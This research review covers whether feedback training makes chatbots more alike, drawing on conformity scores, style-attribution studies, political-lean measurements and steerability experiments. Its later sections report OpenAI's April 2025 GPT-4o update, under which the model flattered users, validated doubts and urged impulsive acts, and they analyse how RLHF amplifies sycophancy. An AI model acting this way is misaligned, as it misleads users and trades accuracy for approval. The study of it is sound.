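Claude's scores fell furthest and then partly recovered. Anthropic sells Claude in several versions, including Sonnet, Opus and Fable. Opus 4.5 scored 1.00, making it the most conformist of all 105 models, and the next three Opus releases scored between 1.12 and 1.21. In the fifth generation, Fable 5 scored 1.76 and Opus 5 scored 1.67, but Sonnet 5 stayed low at 1.19. Fable 5.1 then fell to 1.30, while Sonnet 5.5 rose to 1.98. Anthropic trains a chosen character into Claude, but the census contains no evidence linking these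 changes to that training.

Across the 58 models in the six families, the rank correlation between release order and score is −0.27, where −1 would mean that every release scored lower than the one before it. Shuffling the release order produces a trend this strong only about 4% of the time, so the drift toward conformity looks real but weak.

However, the release order also mixes large and small models. Gemini's history runs from a Pro model to a Flash model, and the two had different scores even within one generation (2.11 for 2.5 Pro and 1.63 for 2.5 Flash). When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which chance could easily produce. Leaving out Claude brings it back to −0.40, but Parikh chose that exclusion after seeing the results. The test therefore shows a decline in four of the six families but doesn't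 establish a general law.

Parikh also scored every model against panels with equal numbers of models from three periods, and the ranking hardly changed. This suggests that older models don't look unusual merely because the original panel contains so many recent ones.

Where conformity increased, it increased most in categories that already had a strong favourite. In those categories, the average fell from 1.04 bits for the oldest model in each family to 0.48 for the newest, roughly the change from giving answers that half the other models give to giving answers that 70% of them give. In the most open categories, the average fell less, from 2.90 bits to 2.51.

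### Steady habits and random spread

A model can get a high score by consistently giving unusual answers or by giving scattered ones. Fable 5 answered "gouda" when asked for a cheese and "mango" when asked for a fruit, eight times out of eight. WizardLM-2, an older open model, scored 3.04 mostly because its answers were scattered. When Parikh set the temperature to zero, so that a model gives its most likely answer each time, WizardLM-2 dropped to 0.94, the lowest score in that test, because its most likely answers were ordinary.

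A character trait is a stable tendency, so Fable 5's consistent choice of gouda is a better analogy for character than WizardLM-2's varied answers. The temperature setting had no effect on 47 of the 105 models as served, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. Parikh therefore also scored only each model's most frequent answer per category. Fable 5 still stood apart on that measure, scoring 1.81 compared with 1.08 for Sonnet 5.

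The distinction matters for the most striking case in the census, DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2, which descend from the same base model but score 1.61 and 3.23. The older model gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, and the newer one did so in only 7. The score doubled without a change of base model, so later training can clearly make a model more unusual. At temperature zero, though, the scores were 1.48 and 2.03, so about two-thirds of the gap arose because the newer model's answers varied more. The rest reflects different favourites, as the two models' most common answers differed in 40 categories. Between the releases, DeepSeek continued the general training and adopted a new recipe for reinforcement learning, and the census can't separate their effects.

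Turning reasoning on or off can change a model's score nearly as much as a new release does. For 25 models that can answer with or without written reasoning, the average score was 1.54 bits under their usual settings and 2.10 with reasoning turned off. That difference of 0.56 bits is about two-thirds of GPT's fall since GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no reasoning mode. Some of the apparent drift toward conformity may therefore come from models reasoning before they answer rather than from users' preferences.

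### Longer answers and the Artificial Hivemind

We can't tell from a chatbot's choice of tree whether it is warm, candid or funny. Longer answers are closer to what users notice, and the best-known evidence on them comes from Jiang and colleagues, who coined the term "Artificial Hivemind" for the sameness they found. Schaeffer and colleagues objected to the study's similarity threshold, and the effect is smaller but still present after accounting for their objection.

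The dispute also covers the study's main example, metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted answers from 25 models and saw two clusters, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had an AI model label answers from 43 of the models in the wider study. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in 3.3%. The supposed second cluster was one of many rare ideas, which if anything makes the models look more alike on this prompt. But time was a favourable choice of topic, because it produced the most repetitive answers within each model of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

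Some of the overlap is word for word, so no similarity threshold is needed to detect it. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". But another of Jiang and colleagues' results is weaker evidence of a hivemind. For each prompt, they pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models, picked out the 50 most similar to one another, and found that these came from about 8 models on average. The number would be 1 if every model had its own way of answering, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Eight is closer to 1 than to 22, so the models kept much of their individuality.

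*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) adds the human comparison that both studies lacked, and reports that 245 of 253 pairs of models gave more similar answers than people did. That supports the impression that models are alike, but like the earlier studies, it measures similarity at only one point in time, so it can't show whether models are growing more alike.

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used one set of prompts asking for unusual uses of everyday objects and another of 100 open-ended requests from real users. They then measured the embedding distance between answers from different companies' models released at about the same time. The distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 for the unusual uses, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the users' requests,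 which are much closer to ordinary chat. It fell whichever model represented each family, but each model answered each prompt only once, and the result relies on one kind of measure.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, applied 25 measures to 15 open models, one from each of five families for each year from 2024 to 2026. The models grew closer in embedding distance, as Patel and colleagues would predict, but grew further apart on most of the measures that showed a clear change.

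| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | −10% |
| Use of lists | −40% |
| Sentence-by-sentence content | +10% |
| Richness of vocabulary | +78% |
| How answers open | +85% |
| How answers close | +169% |

The embedding and the sentence-by-sentence measure give different results even for content. Qiu and colleagues asked people to judge how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning, and the sentence-by-sentence measure correlated better with those judgments (0.61) than the embedding did (0.42). The embedding hardly reflected people's judgments of form. Two chatbots could give the same advice about descaling a kettle, one with a deadpan remark and the other with a cheerful offer of more help, and an embedding might rate the answers as nearly identical.

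Meanwhile, answers from a single model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that clearly changed. So diversity loss and convergence went in opposite directions on many measures. The models were fairly small, and their sizes varied from year to year, so these results may not hold for the largest commercial chatbots.

Qiu and colleagues also followed Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 through training, and preference tuning did bring these two models closer together. The embedding distance between them was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Their wording also became more alike, but their headings, openings and closings had drifted further apart by the end. The same institute built both models, so shared methods and data may account for some of the convergence. This limited result suggests that preference tuning can make the content of answers more alike while preserving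 or even increasing differences in presentation.

### Recognising a model by its prose

If chatbots were losing their individual styles, it should be getting hard to tell which one wrote an answer. It was easy in early 2025. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. The classifier identified which chatbot wrote a new answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

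A classifier can succeed on trivial cues such as bold type, so high accuracy alone doesn't prove much about character. Sun and colleagues therefore repeated the test on four open models after telling them to use plain text, and accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. It also stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the answers. Part of what distinguishes the models must therefore be what they say and how they approach an answer.

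Sun and colleagues also found that the finished versions of those four models were easier to tell apart than their base versions (96.3% against 87.3%). The two tests used different prompts, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, if training after the base stage mainly erased differences, we would expect the finished versions to be harder to tell apart.

Newer models remain recognisable. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) used a simpler classifier on models from eight families and got 81% right, against 12.5% by chance. It still got 56% after they paraphrased every answer and removed formatting and punctuation. Successive releases from one developer were much harder to tell apart. For pairs of large Llama models from versions 3.1, 3.3 and 4, accuracy was between 66% and 72%, against 50% by chance. This suggests that much of a family's manner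 carries over from one release to the next.

By late 2026 the best chatbots could tell which developer's model had written a text, without any training for the task. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models and asked other models to name the model that wrote each one. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon picked the right developer for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but they could rarely name the exact release. When the text came from a 2026 model, Fable 5.2 named the right release once in 1,792 attempts. Most of its errors were older models from the same developer.

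Their explanations also describe something like character, with GPT hedging its claims and favoring aphorisms, Claude showing a dry wit and ending quietly, and Gemini piling on intensifiers and clichés. Claude models have several of the lowest scores in Parikh's census, so a model can name the same trees and tools as other models and still write in a distinctive way. This is the main reason not to read the census as a measure of lost character.

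Some releases have lost their recognisable style, but apparently not because of user feedback. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 77% of those by its successor, K2.6. The three strongest detectors all attributed nearly every text by the next release, Kimi K3, to Claude, and noted the same dry wit. The two besides Fable 5.2 had already mistaken most texts by the earlier Kimi K2 for Claude's, but had found far fewer of Claude's traits in them. Desai and colleagues point out that Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distillation, which here means training its models on Claude's answers. If distillation explains the change, users' preferences need not have played any part.

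## Whether opinions move toward an average, a majority or one group

Training on user feedback could make a model's opinions more conventional even if its prose stays recognisable. People who worry about this often predict that the model's views will move toward the population mean, which could refer to outcomes that would look quite different to users.

Suppose 60% of adults in a country think schools should require uniforms and 40% disagree. A model that reproduced the spread of opinion would favour uniforms in about 60% of its answers. A model that had adopted the majority view would favour them nearly every time. A model that had adopted the views of one group, such as graduates who mostly oppose uniforms, would argue against them nearly every time. A literal average makes sense only when the answers lie on a scale, such as how high a tax should be. Even then, few people may hold the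 average position.

### How 60% becomes 98%

The usual link between score gaps and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the gap that fits their choices is

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405

Under the penalised reward described earlier, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.405 / β), or 1.5^(1/β). The table shows the share of answers that favour A at the optimum for two reference models, one that was evenly split and one that favoured A 20% of the time.

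| β | Even reference | Reference favours A 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 21% |
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% |

When the reference model is evenly split and β is exactly 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' split. This is a coincidence, since nothing in the objective requires it, and the same β gives 27% from the other starting point. With a β of 0.1, a modest majority among raters becomes near-unanimity in the model from either starting point.

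The reward gap also doesn't show who disagreed. A 60–40 split could come from a hundred people who all waver, or from two firm camps. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model, including who the rater is. They prove that, with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores an answer by how often it beats the alternatives, regardless of how much people care. If 60 raters slightly prefer A and 40 would find A useless, A still gets the higher reward. They propose estimating a range of scores for each answer, because a wide range can reveal disagreement that a single score doesn't show.

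A single reward can leave people who are consistently in the minority with almost nothing they would have chosen. Karouzos and colleagues cite *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that one reward can amplify a majority preference to near-total dominance. To address this, Chakraborty and colleagues propose learning separate rewards for groups with different preferences, then training the model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst.

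Training amplifies the majority opinion among the raters, so it can amplify the views of a group that is a minority nationally. If a developer's raters come mostly from the graduates in the uniform example, and 70% of them oppose uniforms, a β of 0.1 produces a model that opposes uniforms in more than 99.9% of its answers.

### Training on divided preferences

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether a model still moves to one side when the preference data conflict. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question had two reasonable answers that expressed opposite ends of a cultural value. For each of six values, they trained reward models to favour one end or the other, then used them to train Llama 3.1. In some runs every preference label favoured the chosen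 end, and in others they reversed the labels on 25% or 45% of the training questions.

The table shows how often the finished models chose the favoured side on new questions without being told which side to take. The paper's β is the inverse of the β in the formula above, so the values here are converted to match.

| Labels for and against the favoured side | Strongest penalty (β = 0.2) | Weakest penalty (β = 0.001) |
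|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 52% | 92% |
| 75 / 25 | 58% | 93% |
| 55 / 45 | 47% | 70% |

The models mostly kept the side they had preferred before training when the penalty was strongest. When it was weakest, a three-quarters majority had the same effect as unanimity, and even a 55–45 split moved the models well past 55%.

The results match the arithmetic in direction but not in size. A true 75–25 vote on each question should give a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, but the typical gaps Dierking and colleagues measured were between 0.03 and 0.26. Each of their questions had only one label, and the labels disagreed across questions, so the reward models had to infer a general rule. After 75–25 training, they learned the majority's rule and applied it to nearly every question. After 55–45 training, they were close to guessing on some values, which explains why those models moved less.

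### Whose views the models took on

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), is the best-known early evidence that chatbots adopt one group's opinions. It took about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and compared the probability a model gave each option with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Base models' answers were closest to those of groups such as moderates and people with lower incomes. The answers of OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to those of people who were liberal, well educated and well off. One of these models, text-davinci-003, gave more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden's performance as president, so it had also lost the disagreement within such groups. Far fewer than 99% of Americans approved, so the model can't have been following the national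 majority.

Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones still tend to lean left. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that base models from three open families were close to neutral overall and that no model, tuned or untuned, was clearly on the right. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), all but one of the eight chatbots, Grok, scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal).

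Models' political lean is milder in real conversations than in questionnaires. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) classified answers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had given to users who raised political subjects. About 81% were neither liberal nor conservative, 13% were liberal and 6.5% were conservative. Newer models from other developers leaned further, with liberal answers outnumbering conservative ones by 12.5 to 23.5 percentage points. The three AI judges that classified the answers agreed only moderately, so the exact margins are uncertain. Still, a shared liberal lean is hard to reconcile with the idea that training moves models to the middle of public opinion.

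### Examples set the stance, preferences mostly set the style

That lean need not come from preference tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on 550 contested questions during supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. An AI judge classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed stances early and strongly. When a three-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of being neutral on immigration rose by 0.38. Most of that rise came in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, hardly became more neutral but supported immigration more often. This difference matches the training data, in which about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples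 were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Both datasets were created mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so their effect on opinions was accidental.

Preference tuning on two popular datasets then changed stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data, where the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed in length, tone or writing style. Ordinary preference data can therefore teach a model a lot about manner but little about opinion.

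Opinions still moved somewhat. After training on one of the datasets, the probability of a supportive answer on climate change rose by 0.20 with a standard RLHF algorithm and by 0.27 with SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model. Neutral answers became less common with every algorithm on all three topics for which the researchers give figures. These changes are modest, but they come from a single round of training.

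Bhatia and colleagues tested preference tuning on data that do contain opinions by writing 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. RLHF barely moved the Llama model on immigration in either direction because it penalizes straying from the SFT model. A smaller penalty allowed more movement. The SFT model already leaned toward supporting immigration, and DPO greatly strengthened that support when the preferred answers shared it, but moved the model only partway toward opposition when they opposed immigration. The earlier stability therefore came from both the data and the penalty, and both can vary in preference tuning.

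Olmo 3's answers to the same kind of question became much less varied over training. Karouzos and colleagues tested the models on prompts from PRISM, which were written by people in 75 countries and cover many contested subjects. The average distance between answers was 78% lower for the finished Think model than for the base model, compared with an average drop of 62% across all their tasks.

Embeddings are a poor guide to disagreement, since an essay for school uniforms and one against them share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that detects whether one answer contradicts or implies another. On PRISM, contradictions still outweighed implications in Think's answers, but no longer did in Instruct's. So the answers from the Instruct line, which was trained on more varied examples, came to agree with one another. Think's contradictions may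 reflect a real range of views or mere inconsistency, and the researchers couldn't tell which.

### Opinions from one version to the next

If repeated feedback moved a model's opinions in a steady direction, the shift should be visible across successive versions of ChatGPT. Two studies found movement toward the centre. Liu, Panwang and Gu (2025), in *“Turning right”?*, gave several ChatGPT versions the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places the respondent on an economic and a social scale. Across more than 3,000 tests, newer versions were still on the libertarian left, but further right than older ones. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 and also found the newer versions less left-leaning.

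*Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) tested three of the same models on the Political Compass in English and Spanish and found GPT-5.2 furthest to the left. Negative scores are left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis.

| Model | Economic, English | Economic, Spanish | Social, English | Social, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −2.77 | −1.72 | −4.15 | −4.24 |
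| GPT-4o | −1.86 | −2.15 | −4.57 | −4.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | −3.65 | −3.34 | −5.20 | −5.77 |

On economics, GPT-4o is to the right of GPT-3.5 in English and to its left in Spanish, so the direction of drift between those two models depends on the language tested. On social questions, the models became steadily more libertarian in both languages, moving away from the centre.

Part of the conflict with Aksoy and colleagues may come from how Levy Yeyati and colleagues measured opinions. They forced every answer onto a four-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and averaged over one neutral prompt and five that assigned the model an Argentine political identity. Their scores therefore mix the model's default opinions with those it gives when playing someone else. Still, if the direction of drift depends this much on how researchers ask, the drift can't be very strong.

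*Changing Tunes* found more gradual change. It tracked weekly answers from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models to 200 questions on 12 political topics over 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral, with a small but growing shift to the right, often around a new release. The models also hedged more over time. This could reflect a pull toward inoffensive answers, but a developer's decision to make its models more cautious would produce the same trend.

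A model's answers can change without a new version name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared moral judgments from one supposedly fixed model in June and August. One component of its bias had halved, a related component hadn't changed, and the model had begun refusing two questions about veterinary decisions. The paper attributes changes like these to the company's systems for serving the model, which outsiders can't hold constant. Answers also vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that in an early comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 releases, the same version gave inconsistent answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. It adds that none of the drift studies it reviews states the smallest change its method could detect.

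None of these studies connects a shift in opinion to users' feedback. Between releases, companies also change the example answers, the written instructions that accompany every conversation, and their policies on political subjects.

### When a narrow default is intended

A developer may reasonably object that a political chatbot with a wide range of opinions is a bad product, because two people who ask about immigration could get opposite advice by chance. OpenAI has made even-handedness an explicit goal, and its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The test counts a response as biased if the model offers personal opinions, covers one side more fully or escalates a user's charged language. By that standard, a model that gives everyone the same balanced account has improved, although it would score lower on any measure of diversity.

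OpenAI found 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). Outside testing also showed an improvement in GPT-5 but suggests it didn't last. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored how equally models treat matched requests from opposing political sides, in tone and in helpfulness. GPT-4o scored 40%, GPT-5 scored 65%, GPT-5.2 scored 43%, and GPT-5.5 scored 57%. Grok's scores also rose and fell. A quality can therefore strengthen or weaken from one release to the next even when the developer is trying to improve it.

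Even-handedness can also fail for some users and not others. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer model no longer accommodated liberal users' views on abortion but still accommodated those of conservative users.

The developer also replies that a default matters little if users can ask for something else. A model might write against school uniforms when the user specifies no view, but write an excellent case for them when asked. Dierking and colleagues call this ability steerability, and they tested whether models keep it when training narrows the default.

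In one study's harshest experiment, researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama 3.1 on answers from only one side of a cultural value. Before this training, the model could follow instructions to take either side on 88% of new questions. Afterwards, it could do so on only 0.9%, and without instructions it chose the trained side every time. The effect was just as strong for questions about work and family, which the training had left out.

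Much of the problem seemed to be that the model could no longer match answers to instructions. When asked which of two answers expressed a given value, it identified both correctly for 76% of questions before training and 11% after. Dierking and colleagues then trained it briefly on this matching task, with examples from both sides. Steerability recovered to 95%, while the default stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. The matching prompts closely resembled the steering prompts, which may account for some of the recovery. Some of the retrained models also often gave malformed answers when writing freely. But the result shows that a developer can keep a narrow default and still be able to steer the model to other answers.

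The strength of the penalty, β, also matters. When the researchers applied DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, the default moved almost completely to the trained side at every setting. But the model could still take either side on more than 80% of questions with a β of 2, compared with fewer than 25% with a β of 0.05. Two models with nearly identical defaults can therefore differ widely in what they will do on request, and a test that uses only neutral prompts would miss the difference.

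These multiple-choice figures exaggerate what a user would notice. Llama 3.1 was also asked to argue in its own words for the side that training had opposed. A judge rated its answers on a scale where 4 is balanced and 7 is full agreement with the instruction, and training lowered the rating from 6.28 to 5.12. The trained model argued less strongly for that side but still supported it, even though it almost never picked it from a list.

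The model was harder to steer on real political opinions, even before training. Dierking and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment with Pew questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans give opposite answers. Before this training, the model gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of new questions and could follow both groups' positions on only 46%. One-sided training reduced the second figure to 31%, and the matching exercise raised it to 66%.

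Developers train commercial chatbots on a mixture of aims, and no public evidence suggests that any major developer trains only toward one side of a value. In ordinary use, chatbots can still express a wide range of viewpoints. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, a lay summary of Aksoy and colleagues' study published by Statistics Views, reports that ChatGPT versions convincingly imitate particular political perspectives when told to.

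In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) asked seven chat models 100 open-ended questions from real users and measured how widely the opinions in their answers ranged. Giving the model a one-sentence description of a different occupation each time, such as elementary school teacher, widened the range in all seven. Asking it to consider diverse perspectives, or raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, had almost no effect. So the models can still express other opinions, but a user has to give them a particular standpoint to get those opinions. A wider range doesn't prove that the answers resemble what real schoolteachers think.

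Most people never specify a standpoint, so the default matters even in a perfectly steerable model. Dierking and colleagues propose letting the developer choose the mix of views directly. Their method adds a second penalty to ordinary RLHF, for departing from a target such as 60% for uniforms and 40% against. At the optimum, this penalty changes how often each view appears, but the relative odds of the answers within each view are the same as under ordinary RLHF. If RLHF alone would favour uniforms 98% of the time and the two penalties have equal weight, the result is about 90%. A heavier second penalty brings it closer to 60%. In two preliminary runs on a Llama model, they rewarded one side of one cultural value and set a target mix for another. The model moved to the rewarded side on the first value, and its answers on the second moved closer to the target.

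## When thumbs-up data changed ChatGPT's manner: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has itself linked one change in ChatGPT's manner to user feedback, whereas the studies of political drift couldn't tie any change in its answers to feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

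### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and had since released five major updates aimed at personality and helpfulness. Its *Model Release Notes* describe five general updates between August 2024 and March 2025. In the August note, OpenAI says that users tended to prefer the new version, but that it couldn't say exactly how the answers differed. The model used more emoji after the January update and, according to early testers, slightly fewer after the March one, so its emoji use, at least, didn't move steadily in one direction.

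Each update combined many changes that OpenAI had tested separately. The April update included new ways of using feedback and memory, along with fresher data. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. In April it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This may not have been the first use of such clicks, since *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement about the update, describes them as a normal part of how the company shapes its models.

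OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". Memory made the problem worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Training the same update without the thumbs signal would test how much that signal contributed, but OpenAI has published no such comparison.

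A made-up example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 1.0 higher. Two proposed changes each move 20% of the total weight from the primary reward to the thumbs reward. The model initially flatters people in 10% of its answers, and β, the penalty on drift, is 0.1.

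| Changes adopted | Weight on primary and thumbs rewards | Candid answer's lead | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% and 0% | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| One | 80% and 20% | 0.2 | 1.5% |
| Both | 60% and 40% | −0.1 | 23% |

Flattery becomes rarer than it was at the start with either change alone, but more than doubles with both, because the combined reward is higher for the flattering answer. A team that tested the changes separately would not see this increase.

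### Why the tests passed

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good, as did its A/B test with a small number of users. The A/B test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other measures, so it partly relied on the same signal as the new reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, even if its advice hasn't improved.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which their hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy either, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and the company's Model Spec, its written guide to model behavior, discourages it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update, which it now says was the wrong call.

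Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery. The full rollback began the next day and took about 24 hours. The company then said it would:

- treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good
- add sycophancy tests to its release process
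- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

The last of these was a real change, because in the 25 April release notes OpenAI had described "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive and hadn't mentioned the thumbs reward.

ChatGPT's manner changed sharply in a single update and became more conspicuous, unlike the slow fade into blandness that people worry about. Candour, an intended trait, had weakened, but there is no evidence either way about the variety of the answers. The sudden change was also easier to fix than a gradual one would have been. OpenAI noticed it within days and could return to the previous version. If a trait had weakened slightly in each of ten updates, there would be no obvious version to restore.

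### What people reward when they compare answers

OpenAI hasn't published its click data, but researchers can study public collections of preferences. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had an AI judge read pairs of answers and pick the one that showed more of a given trait, such as confidence. They then checked how often people had preferred the same answer. Their score, which they call strength, is

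strength = share of pairs that differ in the trait × agreement beyond chance

If 80% of pairs differ in confidence, and people prefer the more confident answer in 60% of those, agreement beyond chance is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, and the strength is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A strength of 1 would mean that people always chose the answer with more of the trait, and −1 that they always chose the one with less.

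The table shows the most and least favoured traits in 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers.

| Favoured | Strength | Disfavoured | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured formatting | 0.17 | Conciseness | −0.09 |
| Length | 0.16 | Evasive tone | −0.07 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.11 | Admitting limits or uncertainty | −0.05 |
| More examples | 0.10 | Refusing to answer | −0.05 |
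| Confidence | 0.10 | Ending with a follow-up question | −0.03 |

The list includes neither praise nor agreement. But visitors rewarded confidence and slightly penalised admissions of uncertainty, so training on these choices could make a candid model less likely to say when it isn't sure. The preferences are mild. Even if every pair differed in formatting, a strength of 0.17 would mean that people chose the more structured answer only 58.5% of the time. As the uniforms example showed, though, training with a weak penalty on drift can turn a majority like that into near-unanimity.

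Changing the judges affects the strength of preferences more than which traits they favour. In MultiPref, a dataset in which several kinds of judge rated the same conversations, the preference for longer answers was 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among other people and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Replacing people with GPT-4 Turbo would therefore increase the pressure toward long answers. Preferences about tone depend more on the setting. In PRISM, which covers many contested subjects, people preferred politer and less casual answers.

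These figures are correlations, and a reader who picks a longer answer may want the extra information. They also come from side-by-side comparisons, not thumbs-up clicks.

Findeis and colleagues also applied their method to models, comparing about a year of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini releases with GPT-4o on 500 prompts. ChatGPT's personality was the least stable of the three. The three families grew more alike in how much they complimented users but still differed in their use of bold and italics. The most extreme contrast was between two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The version on Chatbot Arena was almost always wordier (0.97) and more enthusiastic (0.95) than the public release. The comparison doesn't show why they differed, but length is one of the traits that Arena visitors reward.

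### When training amplifies agreement

Raters can like agreement without training making a model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition. They consider prompts in which the user believes something false, and divide the model's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let *p* be the share that agree before training, and let *m* be the average of exp(reward / β) within a group. With β defined as before (their own β is its inverse), the ideal result of training is

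change in *p* = *p*(1 − *p*) × (*m* for agreeing answers − *m* for correcting answers) / (average of exp(reward / β) over all answers)

Agreement therefore grows exactly when *m* is larger for the agreeing answers. If the penalty is strong, this amounts to comparing average rewards. Because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), training hardly changes a model that almost never endorses a false belief, whatever the raters like.

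With a weaker penalty, a few very high-scoring answers can decide the outcome. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 99% of the agreeing answers score 0 and 1% score 3, perhaps because they are unusually charming. Corrections have a much higher average score. At a β of 1, training reduces agreement from 20% to 15%. At a β of 0.5, the same rewards raise it from 20% to 32%, so a developer who checked only the average scores would predict the wrong direction.

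The bias in the reward comes from the raters. If the reward model fits their choices, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones when the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, are positive. This average can be negative even when raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. For example, if they prefer it by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten but prefer the correcting answer by 95 to 5 in the tenth, the average is slightly negative.

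Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor sycophancy by adding a user's mistaken suggestion to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several answers from a chat model and kept the highest-scoring one, larger samples led to more agreement with the mistake on those questions and less on the others.

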